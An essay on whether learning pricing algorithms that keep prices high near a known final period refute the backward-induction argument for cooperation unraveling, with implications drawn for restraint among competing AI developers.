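# Algorithmic price collusion as a counterexample to the unraveling of cooperation near a known end

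## The unraveling argument and what would count as a counterexample

Game theorists have long argued that cooperation between rivals unravels when both know which of their encounters will be the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final encounter, so neither has one in the encounter before it, and so on back to the start. Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error can keep prices high without reasoning backward from the end, so they look like a counterexample. They therefore also seem to give a reason to expect restraint among competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI), even as the time left to compete grows short.

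### The prisoner's dilemma

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment, with no binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what one player earns.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Two sellers of the same product face roughly this choice, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other seller.

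### Ten rounds, solved backwards

Suppose the same two players play ten rounds, their earnings add up across rounds, and both know from the start that the tenth is the last. Backward induction solves such a game from the last round to the first, assuming at each step that later play will be rational.

Round ten is the last, so the players face the one-round game and both defect, for 1 point each. In round nine they know that round ten will bring 1 each whatever they do now, which adds 1 to every entry in the table. Defection then gives 6 rather than 4 if the other player cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other defects, so both defect. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The later rounds add a fixed sum to every entry, 2 in round eight and 9 in round one, so defection still scores higher whatever the other player does. Both players defect throughout and finish with 10 points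 each, whereas ten rounds of cooperation would have given them 30 each.

*Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games* traces the argument to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book and gives it for any finite number of rounds, not just ten. The argument also applies outside the prisoner's dilemma. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the economist Reinhard Selten's example of a chain store that faces a new entrant in one market after another. The store gains nothing by fighting the last entrant, so a reputation for fighting is worthless in the market before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

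The proof needs three assumptions.

The unraveling argument requires the players to share knowledge of the last round. Private knowledge isn't enough, because in a ten-round game a player who thinks her rival expects an eleventh round cannot be sure what he will do in the tenth. An upper limit on the number of rounds works as well as an exact number. If both know that the game cannot go past round 1,000, they would defect on reaching it, and the backward induction starts there.

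The one-round game must also have a single equilibrium, meaning a single pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Suppose the reward for defecting on a cooperator were 2 instead of 5. Mutual defection would still be an equilibrium, but so would mutual cooperation, since a player who switched to defecting would get 2 instead of 3. The players could then cooperate in the last round only if both had cooperated earlier, so the step "whatever they do now" would fail.

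The last assumption is common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In a single round, a player needs to know only her own payoffs to see that defecting is better for her. Over ten rounds, she must also predict what her rival will do later, which depends on what he predicts about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the players must keep these beliefs even against the evidence. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, each must still expect the other to defect in the ninth.

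Theorists dispute how much this last assumption can justify. The game theorist Ken Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the predicted path. Robert Aumann formally defends the claim that prior common knowledge of rationality keeps play on that path. The two claims are compatible, because Binmore's concerns what happens after someone has left it. *Backward-Induction Arguments* offers a way to restore the induction for ideally rational players, but adds that it implies little for ordinary, imperfect ones.

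### Games without a known end

The induction starts from the last round, so it cannot be applied to a game without one. Game theorists describe such games with a discount factor, δ, the weight a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. The factor can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round, and the arithmetic is the same.

One strategy that can sustain cooperation here is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good. Suppose that both players use it. A player who goes on cooperating earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

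3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting permanently, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

A defector gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in each later round (1 instead of 3), so defection breaks even when the later rounds, weighted by δ, add up to one round. This happens at δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.9 the later rounds add up to nine, and cooperating is worth 30 against 14 for defecting. At δ = 0.4 they add up to two thirds of a round, and defecting is worth 5.67 against 5 for cooperating.

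If δ is the chance of another round, a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. Cooperation unravels in a game of exactly ten rounds, but it need not in a game that lasts ten rounds on average. The theory doesn't predict cooperation in the second game, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from many experiments and finds that people are more likely to cooperate where an equilibrium can support cooperation.

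Most of this is as old as the game itself. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash sent comments on a draft of their report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished games of fixed length from open-ended ones, treated a chance that the game ends and an interest rate as equivalent, described grim trigger, and doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

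A shorter horizon can affect cooperation in two ways. If δ drops and stays at its new level, cooperation in every round survives as long as δ is at least one half. Below that threshold it fails, but without a round-by-round collapse.

If the players can foresee that δ will fall, backward induction still applies even though no round is certain to be the last, as the philosophers Becker and Cudd pointed out. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9 after round one, 0.8 after round two, and so on down to 0.1, where it stays. In round five the players can expect only 0.77 further rounds, less than the one round that grim trigger needs, so both defect. In round four they can expect 1.06 further rounds, which would be just enough if cooperation were going to continue, but they know it stops in round five. They therefore defect in round four too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier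 round. This requires each player to work all this out in advance and to expect the other to have done so, which is a demanding assumption for a shopkeeper and a customer.

### Why AI is thought to shorten the horizon

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the clearest account of how an AI race, a competition between developers or states in which speed brings an advantage and adds to risk, might come to have a foreseeable end. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In its model, two countries choose in each round between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, both countries receive an interim return and the game continues. Otherwise one country reaches AGI first, a one-time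 event that ends the game.

In this model, p takes the place of δ. The interim returns have a weight of p/(1 − p) in each country's total, which is 9 at p = 0.9, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.25 at p = 0.2. When p is close to 1, grim trigger can keep both countries at the baseline pace if mutual restraint brings better interim returns than mutual acceleration. As AGI gets closer, p falls, and the prize for arriving first matters more relative to the threat of later punishment.

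A race of this kind has no known end in the strict sense, because p is constant and no round can be identified as the last. For the unraveling argument to apply, both sides would have to see the chance of arrival rising from year to year, and each would have to know that the other sees it. Then, as in the example of the falling δ, the shrinking horizon would undermine restraint well before the end.

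### The proposed counterexample

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) summarises earlier simulations in which learning agents, programs that learn how to behave by repeated trial and error in the game itself, competed on price. In many of these simulations, the agents came to charge more than the competitive price and answered a rival's price cut with a price war before returning to the high price. Nobody had told them to collude, and they did not work out what a rational rival would do in a final period. Friedrich and colleagues then obtained collusion in simulated markets for goods with a sell-by date, such as airline tickets, where punishment loses its force as the date approaches and backward induction rules collusion out. If agents this simple refrain from undercutting each other, the argument goes, then unraveling is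 not inevitable. AI developers might likewise keep to pacing, which means holding development to the speed at which safety work keeps up, instead of racing at full speed when the end comes into sight.

### Three claims it might refute

The unraveling argument can be read as a theorem, a prediction about how real agents behave, or a forecast about AI races. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the other two.

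The theorem proved above for the ten-round game says that both players defect from the start if they share knowledge of the last round, the one-round game has a single equilibrium, and rationality is common knowledge. Observed behaviour cannot refute this conditional statement, because real players who cooperate in a ten-round game must have failed to meet one of the assumptions. Overturning the theorem would require finding a gap in the proof or showing that its assumptions are inconsistent, and some philosophers have tried to show the latter. They argue that a player could do better by acting irrationally at first, so that her rival doubts her rationality and cooperates with her. The assumptions then seem to imply both that she should defect and that she would do better if she didn't. Pricing algorithms have no bearing on that debate, since they form no beliefs about a rival's rationality.

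The theorem also doesn't apply to games without a known end, and most of the pricing simulations have none. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated roughly 90% of the time through the final round, and the original version of the paper scored this against the backward-induction benchmark. But the prompts had given the round number and never the length of the game. A correction withdrew the comparison, because players who do not know when a game will end may be in equilibrium when they cooperate. For the same reason, high prices in a market without a last period are not a counterexample to the theorem.

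The prediction that real agents defect near a known end matters more to readers interested in behaviour. Experiments can test this prediction if the players know which round is last or have had the chance to learn it. The weak version is that players defect in the last round or the last few, and the strong version is that cooperation unravels all the way back to the first round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports results from ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an announced length. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which fits the weak version and contradicts the strong one. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, which contradicts both. Affonso puts cooperation among people in the final round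 at 10 to 20 per cent.

Whether experience pushes people towards the strong version is unsettled. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, judged the evidence inconclusive after more than half a century of experiments, and they distinguish the forces that start cooperation from those that break it down. Economists have known for decades that people achieve some cooperation in this game, although its only equilibrium is constant defection. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) attributed this to incomplete information about the other player. So a pricing algorithm that colluded up to a known end would add to the many existing exceptions to the theory's prediction.

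The forecast is that restraint among developers in an AI race will unravel as horizons shorten. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is one pessimistic example. Root models the United States and China as players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and finds that repetition makes the competition worse. To count against such a forecast, evidence must be about the race itself, meaning the payoffs its participants face, what each can observe of the others, and how they respond when one slows down.

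Some of the dispute is over whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma at all, which the essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* denies. A race can also go badly without a last round. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed of development continuously and risk a shared disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety. They mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race and not to its history. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When it is high, pacing can be sustained and racing cannot, and in between either can happen. As with grim trigger, cooperation is easier to sustain when firms discount the future less. But it also depends on the size of the danger, which has no counterpart in the ten-round game.

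Pricing algorithms bear on the forecast only by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on how closely the simulated markets resemble an AI race. Four conditions of the typical pricing study may not hold in such a race. First, costs and demand stay the same from one period to the next. Second, the stakes are low, since a seller who misjudges a price loses a little profit and can try again. Third, the players are equals, with similar products and similar ways of responding to each other. Fourth, there is no known end, so an agent always has a further period in which to punish or be punished.

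## How pricing algorithms learn to charge high prices

Most of the simulations behind the proposed counterexample use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989 for a single agent in a stable environment. Economists have since put two or more such agents into one simulated market to see what prices they settle on. Economists disagree about why the prices end up high, and whether the results bear on unraveling depends on the reason.

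### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent needs a list of states, on which it bases its choices, and a list of actions to choose from. In a pricing simulation, the action is a price, and the state is usually the prices that all the sellers charged in the previous period. For each pairing of a state s and an action a, the agent stores a number, Q(s, a). This number estimates the agent's total earnings, with later earnings weighted by the discount factor δ, if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. The agent starts with arbitrary numbers and no information about demand or its rival.

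After every move the agent corrects one number in this table. Suppose it took action a in state s, earned π and found itself in state s′. The new entry is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state. The bracket is the latest evidence: what the agent has just earned, plus the discounted value of the position it has reached. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards that evidence.

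In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rival's retaliation can lower an agent's estimate of the value of defecting. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.95, the learning rate α is 0.15, and both players have just cooperated. The agent's table values cooperating again at 58 and defecting at 60, so it defects and earns 5. In earlier rounds the rival answered defection with defection, which lowered the entries for the state that follows, and the highest of them is now 40. The agent therefore updates toward 5 + 0.95 × 40 = 43, and the entry for defecting falls to 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 43 = 57.45. This is below the 58 for cooperating, so the agent cooperates the next time both players have just cooperated, without having formed any belief about the rival's reasons.

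An agent that always chose the action with the highest entry might never try the best one, so Q-learning agents also explore. With probability ε they pick an action at random, and otherwise they pick the one with the highest entry. In the pricing studies, ε usually declines as ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods and β sets the speed. At β = 0.000004, an agent still picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2 per cent of the time after a million.

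Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment, under certain conditions. The proof doesn't apply when two agents learn at once, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. So researchers have to run simulations to see whether the agents settle on stable policies, and which ones.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

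Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment on which most of the later debate turns. In its main case two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. Buyers divide between the two products and buying neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 gets the share

e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1], with μ = 1/4.

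The 2 measures the quality of the products, the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying neither, and μ measures how much the products differ. A seller that charges slightly more than its rival therefore loses only some of its customers. If the sellers met only once, they would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium, a mark-up of 47 per cent. A monopolist that owned both products would roughly double the mark-up.

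The agents choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. They remember one period, so the state is the pair of prices charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each agent's table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, letting a pair of agents play until neither one's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all the sessions converged, after about 400,000 to several million periods depending on how long the agents explored. With an intermediate amount of exploration, convergence took 850,000 periods on average, which would be several years even if a period lasted only a few minutes. However, the agents began to raise their prices well before they converged.

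To measure the result the economists used the profit gain, which is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at the profits of a joint monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the profit gain lay between 70 and 90 per cent. In the case studied most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), it was 85 per cent. Prices were almost always above the competitive level and rarely as high as a monopolist's. Both prices stayed constant in about 64 per cent of the sessions and moved in short cycles in the rest. The two sellers charged the same price in little more than a quarter of all sessions.

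### What happened after a forced price cut

High prices alone don't show why nobody undercuts. To find out, Calvano and colleagues took a pair of agents that had converged and, for one period, forced one of them to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. Then they let both agents continue with their learned policies.

When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period. Where both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the other agent dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Once the first agent had control again, it also priced low, on average just above its rival. Both prices then climbed back, and in most cases the price war was over within five to seven periods. That was still long enough to make the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and the first agent lost 3 to 4 per cent of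 its discounted profits on average.

Grim trigger, the strategy of never returning to high prices after a price cut, did not appear in any session. Calvano and colleagues explain that exploring agents constantly cut prices by accident, so a pair playing grim trigger would soon get stuck in a price war. Only policies that return to high prices can survive the learning phase.

### A game without a last period

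The sellers in this experiment face no known end. Each agent values future profits as though the market went on forever, and its state includes last period's prices but not the date, so it cannot tell an early period from a late one. With grim trigger, monopoly prices are sustainable in this market when δ is above roughly 0.4, the counterpart of the 1/2 threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents are more patient than that, with a δ of 0.95. Repeated-game theory therefore permits collusion here but does not guarantee it, and it predicts no unraveling. It was surprising that such simple agents reached collusion with no way to communicate.

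Calvano and colleagues also trained pairs of agents at lower discount factors to test whether they take future profits into account. The profit gain fell smoothly with δ, from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at δ = 0.35, and the decline began well before δ reached the grim-trigger threshold. The 16 per cent overstates the remaining collusion, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price, and two sellers who both charged the nearest price above it would already score about 12 per cent. Below 0.35 the profit gain rose slightly, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the update rule, because when δ is low each new payoff weighs more heavily against the existing estimate, which can disrupt learning while a rival is still experimenting.

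The decline counts against using these studies as a counterexample. The algorithms compete harder as the future counts for less, although they never reason about it. If they kept prices high regardless of the horizon, the curve would be flat. However, each pair trained from beginning to end at one fixed δ, so the curve matches the case in which the discount factor drops and stays at its new level, and is not evidence about players who watch an end approach.

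### The case for learned threats

Sellers may keep prices high because a rival's response would make a price cut unprofitable, or because they have failed to notice that a cut would be profitable. Many economists, following Joseph Harrington, reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. Ibrahim Abada and co-authors count any lasting high prices that learning algorithms reach without human design as collusion, since consumers are worse off whatever the mechanism. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) adopts their definition. For the unraveling argument, the mechanism that keeps prices high matters much more than whether it is called collusion.

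Calvano and colleagues argue that the threats to punish undercutting are real. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, made only slightly more than the coarse price list alone would give them. The economists also worked out the best reply to each agent's final policy. In about half of the sessions, both agents were already playing a best reply at the prices they charged, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2 per cent of its discounted profits by not playing one. An agent that had missed the gains from undercutting would have given up far more.

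The price war also suggests that the agents learned to punish price cuts. After a small forced cut, both agents went below the cut price in the next period before raising their prices again. If they had merely been drifting back to their usual prices, they would have started raising them at once. Across learning settings, harsher punishments were associated with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

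The punishments are not fully credible in the strict game-theoretic sense, because very few pairs of algorithms learned optimal replies in all 225 states, including those they had reached only by accident. However, the average loss from suboptimal replies across all states was under 2 per cent.

If Calvano and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the algorithms cooperate because cutting prices now would reduce their later profits, as repeated-game theory describes. They would then illustrate the theory, and their cooperation should weaken when there are no later profits left to protect.

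### Too little exploration

Abada and Xavier Lambin trace the high prices to a failure to explore. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises their experiments and a later theoretical paper by Abada and co-authors. According to this summary, the algorithms retained too little information about the past to threaten punishment for price cuts, and they reached high prices only when the researchers restricted their exploration. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel analysed Q-learning in detail in *Artificial Collusion*. According to Bichler and colleagues, they found no immediate reason to think that it easily leads to collusion.

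Similar algorithms may also explore in step. Karsten Hansen and co-authors studied a method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which favours prices whose profitability is still uncertain. When two identical copies compete and the profits they observe contain little noise, they tend to try the same prices at the same time. Neither then learns what it would earn by undercutting the other, because both cut their prices together.

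Bichler and colleagues tested how often pricing algorithms learn to charge high prices. They ran several bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit at the price they charged, in markets with three kinds of demand. Most converged to competitive prices. High prices persisted only where a few sellers all ran the same version of UCB or all ran Q-learning, and they disappeared quickly when sellers used different algorithms.

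Calvano and colleagues' data partly counter the objection that high prices result from inadequate exploration. In their experiment, the profit gain tended to be largest where agents explored a lot and updated slowly, and mutual best replies were also more common there. Inadequate exploration should produce the opposite pattern. But this evidence applies only to agents that can remember a rival's last price, and Abada and Lambin's agents could not have punished a rival. Each finding may be right for the algorithms that were tested.

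An agent that has never learned that undercutting is profitable will not learn it just because the market is about to close, so its prices could stay high to the very end. That would contradict the prediction that real agents defect near a known end, but it would happen because the agent had missed a profitable move. A player who could see the payoffs would have no reason to keep prices high as the agent does.

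### Values that go stale

Calvano's agents correct only the table entry for the price they charged. An agent can also correct the entries for prices it didn't charge, if it can estimate what they would have earned. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared the two methods. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a market with identical products, prices fell quickly to the competitive level when agents corrected every entry and stayed above it when they corrected one at a time.

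Kasberger and colleagues describe how correcting one entry at a time can produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, two agents that defect in every round earn 1 each, so at δ = 0.95 the entry for defecting again falls towards 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The entry for cooperating hardly changes, because the agents rarely cooperate. If it started at 30, the entry for defecting eventually drops below it, and the agent switches to cooperating. If the other agent happens to switch at about the same time, both earn 3, which makes cooperating look successful. Each would have earned 5 by defecting at that moment, but neither has corrected the relevant entry to reflect this.

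Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza analysed the same process mathematically. In their account, the two agents' estimates become coupled unintentionally, which periodically brings both agents back to cooperation.

This kind of cooperation doesn't depend on the future, so a known end doesn't necessarily disrupt it. It would be a counterexample to the behavioural prediction of unraveling, but a fragile one, because it lasts only while the players don't compare their earnings with what another action would have earned. A firm or government deciding whether to race routinely makes that comparison.

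### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes. In their model one seller, the leader, commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned. The other seller, the follower, then chooses its pricing in its own interest. It may even draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution, ignoring what the leader does, in which case it cannot punish the leader. They prove that if the follower does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a substantial share of monopoly revenue. Their numerical evidence puts this at no less than 2/e, about 74 per cent, of the monopoly price.

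A lottery can have this effect. Suppose that everyone buys from the cheaper seller, nobody will pay more than 1 and production costs nothing. The follower charges 1 with probability 1/e, about 37 per cent. Otherwise it draws a price between 1/e and 1, with the odds set so that its overall chance of charging more than any p in that range is 1/(e × p). A leader that charges p sells only when the follower's price is higher, so it earns p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e on average, whichever p it picks. The follower can then adjust the odds very slightly so that the leader earns most by charging just under 1. The leader's algorithm learns to charge that price, and the follower undercuts it about 63 per cent of the time. Each seller earns about 1/e on average, so buyers pay about 2/e.

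Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if the leader's algorithm meets a somewhat stricter no-regret condition, there is a lottery for the follower such that neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm, so neither is exploiting the other. However, they also show that prices converge to the competitive level when both sellers use common no-regret methods that favour whatever has earned most so far and buyers all go to the cheaper seller. Bichler and colleagues prove a similar result for several kinds of demand.

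This mechanism depends on commitment, not fear of later punishment, so backward induction does not directly undermine it. The leader has handed its pricing to an algorithm and leaves it alone, and the follower can rely on that. The lesson for an AI race would be that arrangements developers cannot easily reverse could sustain restraint, not that restraint persists by itself. Game theorists have long recognised such arrangements as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma.

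Evidence from real markets does not settle the dispute over causes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites research by Assad and co-authors on German petrol stations. Margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations shared a local market and both adopted pricing software, but did not change at stations without a local competitor. This difference is hard to explain unless the software affects competition. But firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the finding is compatible with learned threats and with most of the other explanations.

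### What theory says about Q-learners in repeated games

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) derives where a class of learning algorithms can end up, rather than simulating particular cases. Its main example is actor-critic Q-learning, which keeps its policy separate from its value estimates and gradually adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. Possnig shows that the long-run behaviour of two such agents follows a differential equation. The agents can settle only on its stable points, which are policies they return to after a small disturbance, and each stable point is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

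Possnig then asks whether the competitive outcome is a stable point in a market where firms choose quantities. The answer depends on what the agents observe. If their state is only last period's price, the competitive outcome can be stable, depending only on the payoffs. With a richer state that changes in a particular way in response to the firms' actions, the competitive outcome becomes unstable and the agents never learn it. Under further conditions, they learn a collusive policy with positive probability, keeping output low in one state and punishing with a spell of high output in the other. So agents can in principle learn threats, and at a stable point these threats are not errors.

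Quentin Bertrand and co-authors reached a related result for the prisoner's dilemma. As Kasberger and colleagues describe it, Q-learners can provably converge to cooperative policies, one of which is far from sensible, but whether they do depends on the initial values in their tables.

These theorems support the view that algorithmic collusion can be genuine, but like the simulations they concern games without a last round.

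### Algorithms compared with people

Kasberger and colleagues tested whether algorithms cooperate more than people by having both play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48, and each of these values was combined with four discount factors, which for the human players were the chance of another round. In each of the twelve combinations, they ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with learning settings taken from Calvano and colleagues. For people, they used data from earlier experiments and ran new sessions with 240 participants where data were missing.

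The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, with algorithms before people.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| **0.75** | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| **0.90** | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| **0.95** | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve cases, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both groups mostly cooperated more as the future counted for more. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms almost never did. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in that case, because it needs a δ of only (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4. These results make people a better example than the algorithms of cooperation when the future is short.

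The algorithms also cooperated differently from people, who mostly used grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The algorithms often learned a policy that no people used, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. It cooperates only if both players defected in the round before. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is why the algorithms' cooperation rate at R = 48 is so far below 100 per cent. Either agent could profit by defecting when the other cooperates, which makes this the clearest case in this literature of cooperation that depends on a failure to optimise.

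More exploration shows which cooperation was a mistake. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the average number of random visits to each table entry from 20 to 1,000, the most common policy at high δ and high R became win-stay-lose-shift. This policy cooperates if both players did the same thing last time and defects otherwise, so after a single defection both players defect for one round and then cooperate again. At δ = 0.95 and R of 40 or 48, the algorithms now cooperated slightly more than people. In most other cases where they had cooperated before, they cooperated less. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, for example, 92 per cent of them learned always to defect.

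The payoffs explain the difference. Against win-stay-lose-shift, a defector gains 50 − R at once and loses R − 25 in the next round. At R = 40, the defector gains 10 and then loses 15, so the policy deters defection if the discount factor δ is above two thirds. At R = 32, the defector gains 18 and then loses 7, so no discount factor is high enough to deter defection. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 too, but on these payoffs it is not one. With thorough exploration, the algorithms cooperated where the policy they had found made defection unprofitable, and largely stopped cooperating where it did not.

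Whom the agents learn with also matters. In the main design, as in Calvano's, the same two agents stay together throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues reshuffled partners within groups of ten after each game, as experimenters usually do with people, cooperation among the algorithms stayed below 10 per cent except at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and the remaining cooperation came mostly from grim trigger. Kasberger and colleagues acknowledge that the longer training may account for part of the change. But much of the cooperation in the standard simulations seems to depend on two agents adapting only to each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

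## Learning algorithms in games with a known last period

The simulations described so far had no last round, so the high prices they produced were consistent with repeated-game theory. Friedrich and colleagues tested a case where high prices contradict the theory. They simulated two airlines that sell seats on the same route for the same day, with sales closing at departure. The learning agents that set the prices still charged more than the competitive price, though some cut their prices as departure approached.

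### An airline market with twenty periods

The two sellers are identical. A seat costs 1 to supply, and each period 1,000 potential customers divide between the sellers by the same formula as in Calvano's market. Each seller has 20 periods to sell 8,800 seats, or 440 per period. Every period, the sellers simultaneously each choose one of 15 prices. Before choosing, they see the previous pair of prices, both stocks of unsold seats and the current period.

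Limiting stock to 440 seats per period raises the competitive price from 1.47, as in Calvano's market, to 1.69, because a seller that undercuts its rival cannot serve all the extra customers. The monopoly price is about 1.93. Each seller earns about 305 per period at the competitive price and about 338 at the monopoly price, so perfect collusion would raise profits by only 11 per cent.

The market has too many combinations of prices, stocks and periods for a Q-learning table, so Friedrich and colleagues used neural networks, which they trained with two methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the same long-run values that a table would store. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of charging each price, in small steps, towards prices that did better than expected. Two agents of the same kind played the 20-period market against each other for 1,000 episodes with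 PPO and 50,000 with DQN. The researchers trained 100 pairs with each method, using a different random seed for each pair, and then observed every pair for one more episode.

The collusion index used to score the outcome is based on the sellers' profit gains and is lower when those gains are unequal. It is 0.1 when two sellers each have a profit gain of 0.1, but 0.05 when their gains are 0 and 0.2.

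Over the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. Profits in this market were therefore roughly 5 and 2.5 per cent higher than under competition, well short of what Calvano's agents achieved. Both kinds of agent first learned to price competitively, because early in training each agent's rival chose prices largely at random, and the best reply to such a rival is a competitive price. Prices rose once the random choices became rarer.

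### Prices as departure approaches

The DQN agents raised their prices together during the episode and cut them near the end. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the agents can learn that nobody will punish a late cut, but do not extend this reasoning all the way back to the first period. The late cut also appeared when the researchers removed the stock limit, so it does not depend on scarce seats. In that version, the agents charged high prices from the first period.

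The PPO agents started with high prices and gradually undercut each other, but they still charged collusive prices in the last period. The results for both PPO and DQN contradict the strong version of the prediction, in which cooperation unravels back to the first round. Only the DQN results fit the weak version, in which cooperation fails in the last few rounds.

Longer episodes brought more collusion with both methods, as Friedrich and colleagues had expected, because a longer episode leaves more time to punish a price cut. Hiding the current period from the agents slightly reduced collusion, with the index falling to 0.36 for PPO and 0.19 for DQN. Under the unraveling argument, this should have made collusion easier. However, the agents could still use their own unsold seats to infer roughly how close departure was.

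### What the forced price cuts show

To find out why prices stayed high, Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to cut its price in a single period, either the first or the ninth. The rival responded with a small cut, and both agents soon returned to their earlier prices. Over the episode, the agent that had cut its price neither gained nor lost profit from doing so, and its rival lost only 0.2 per cent of its profit.

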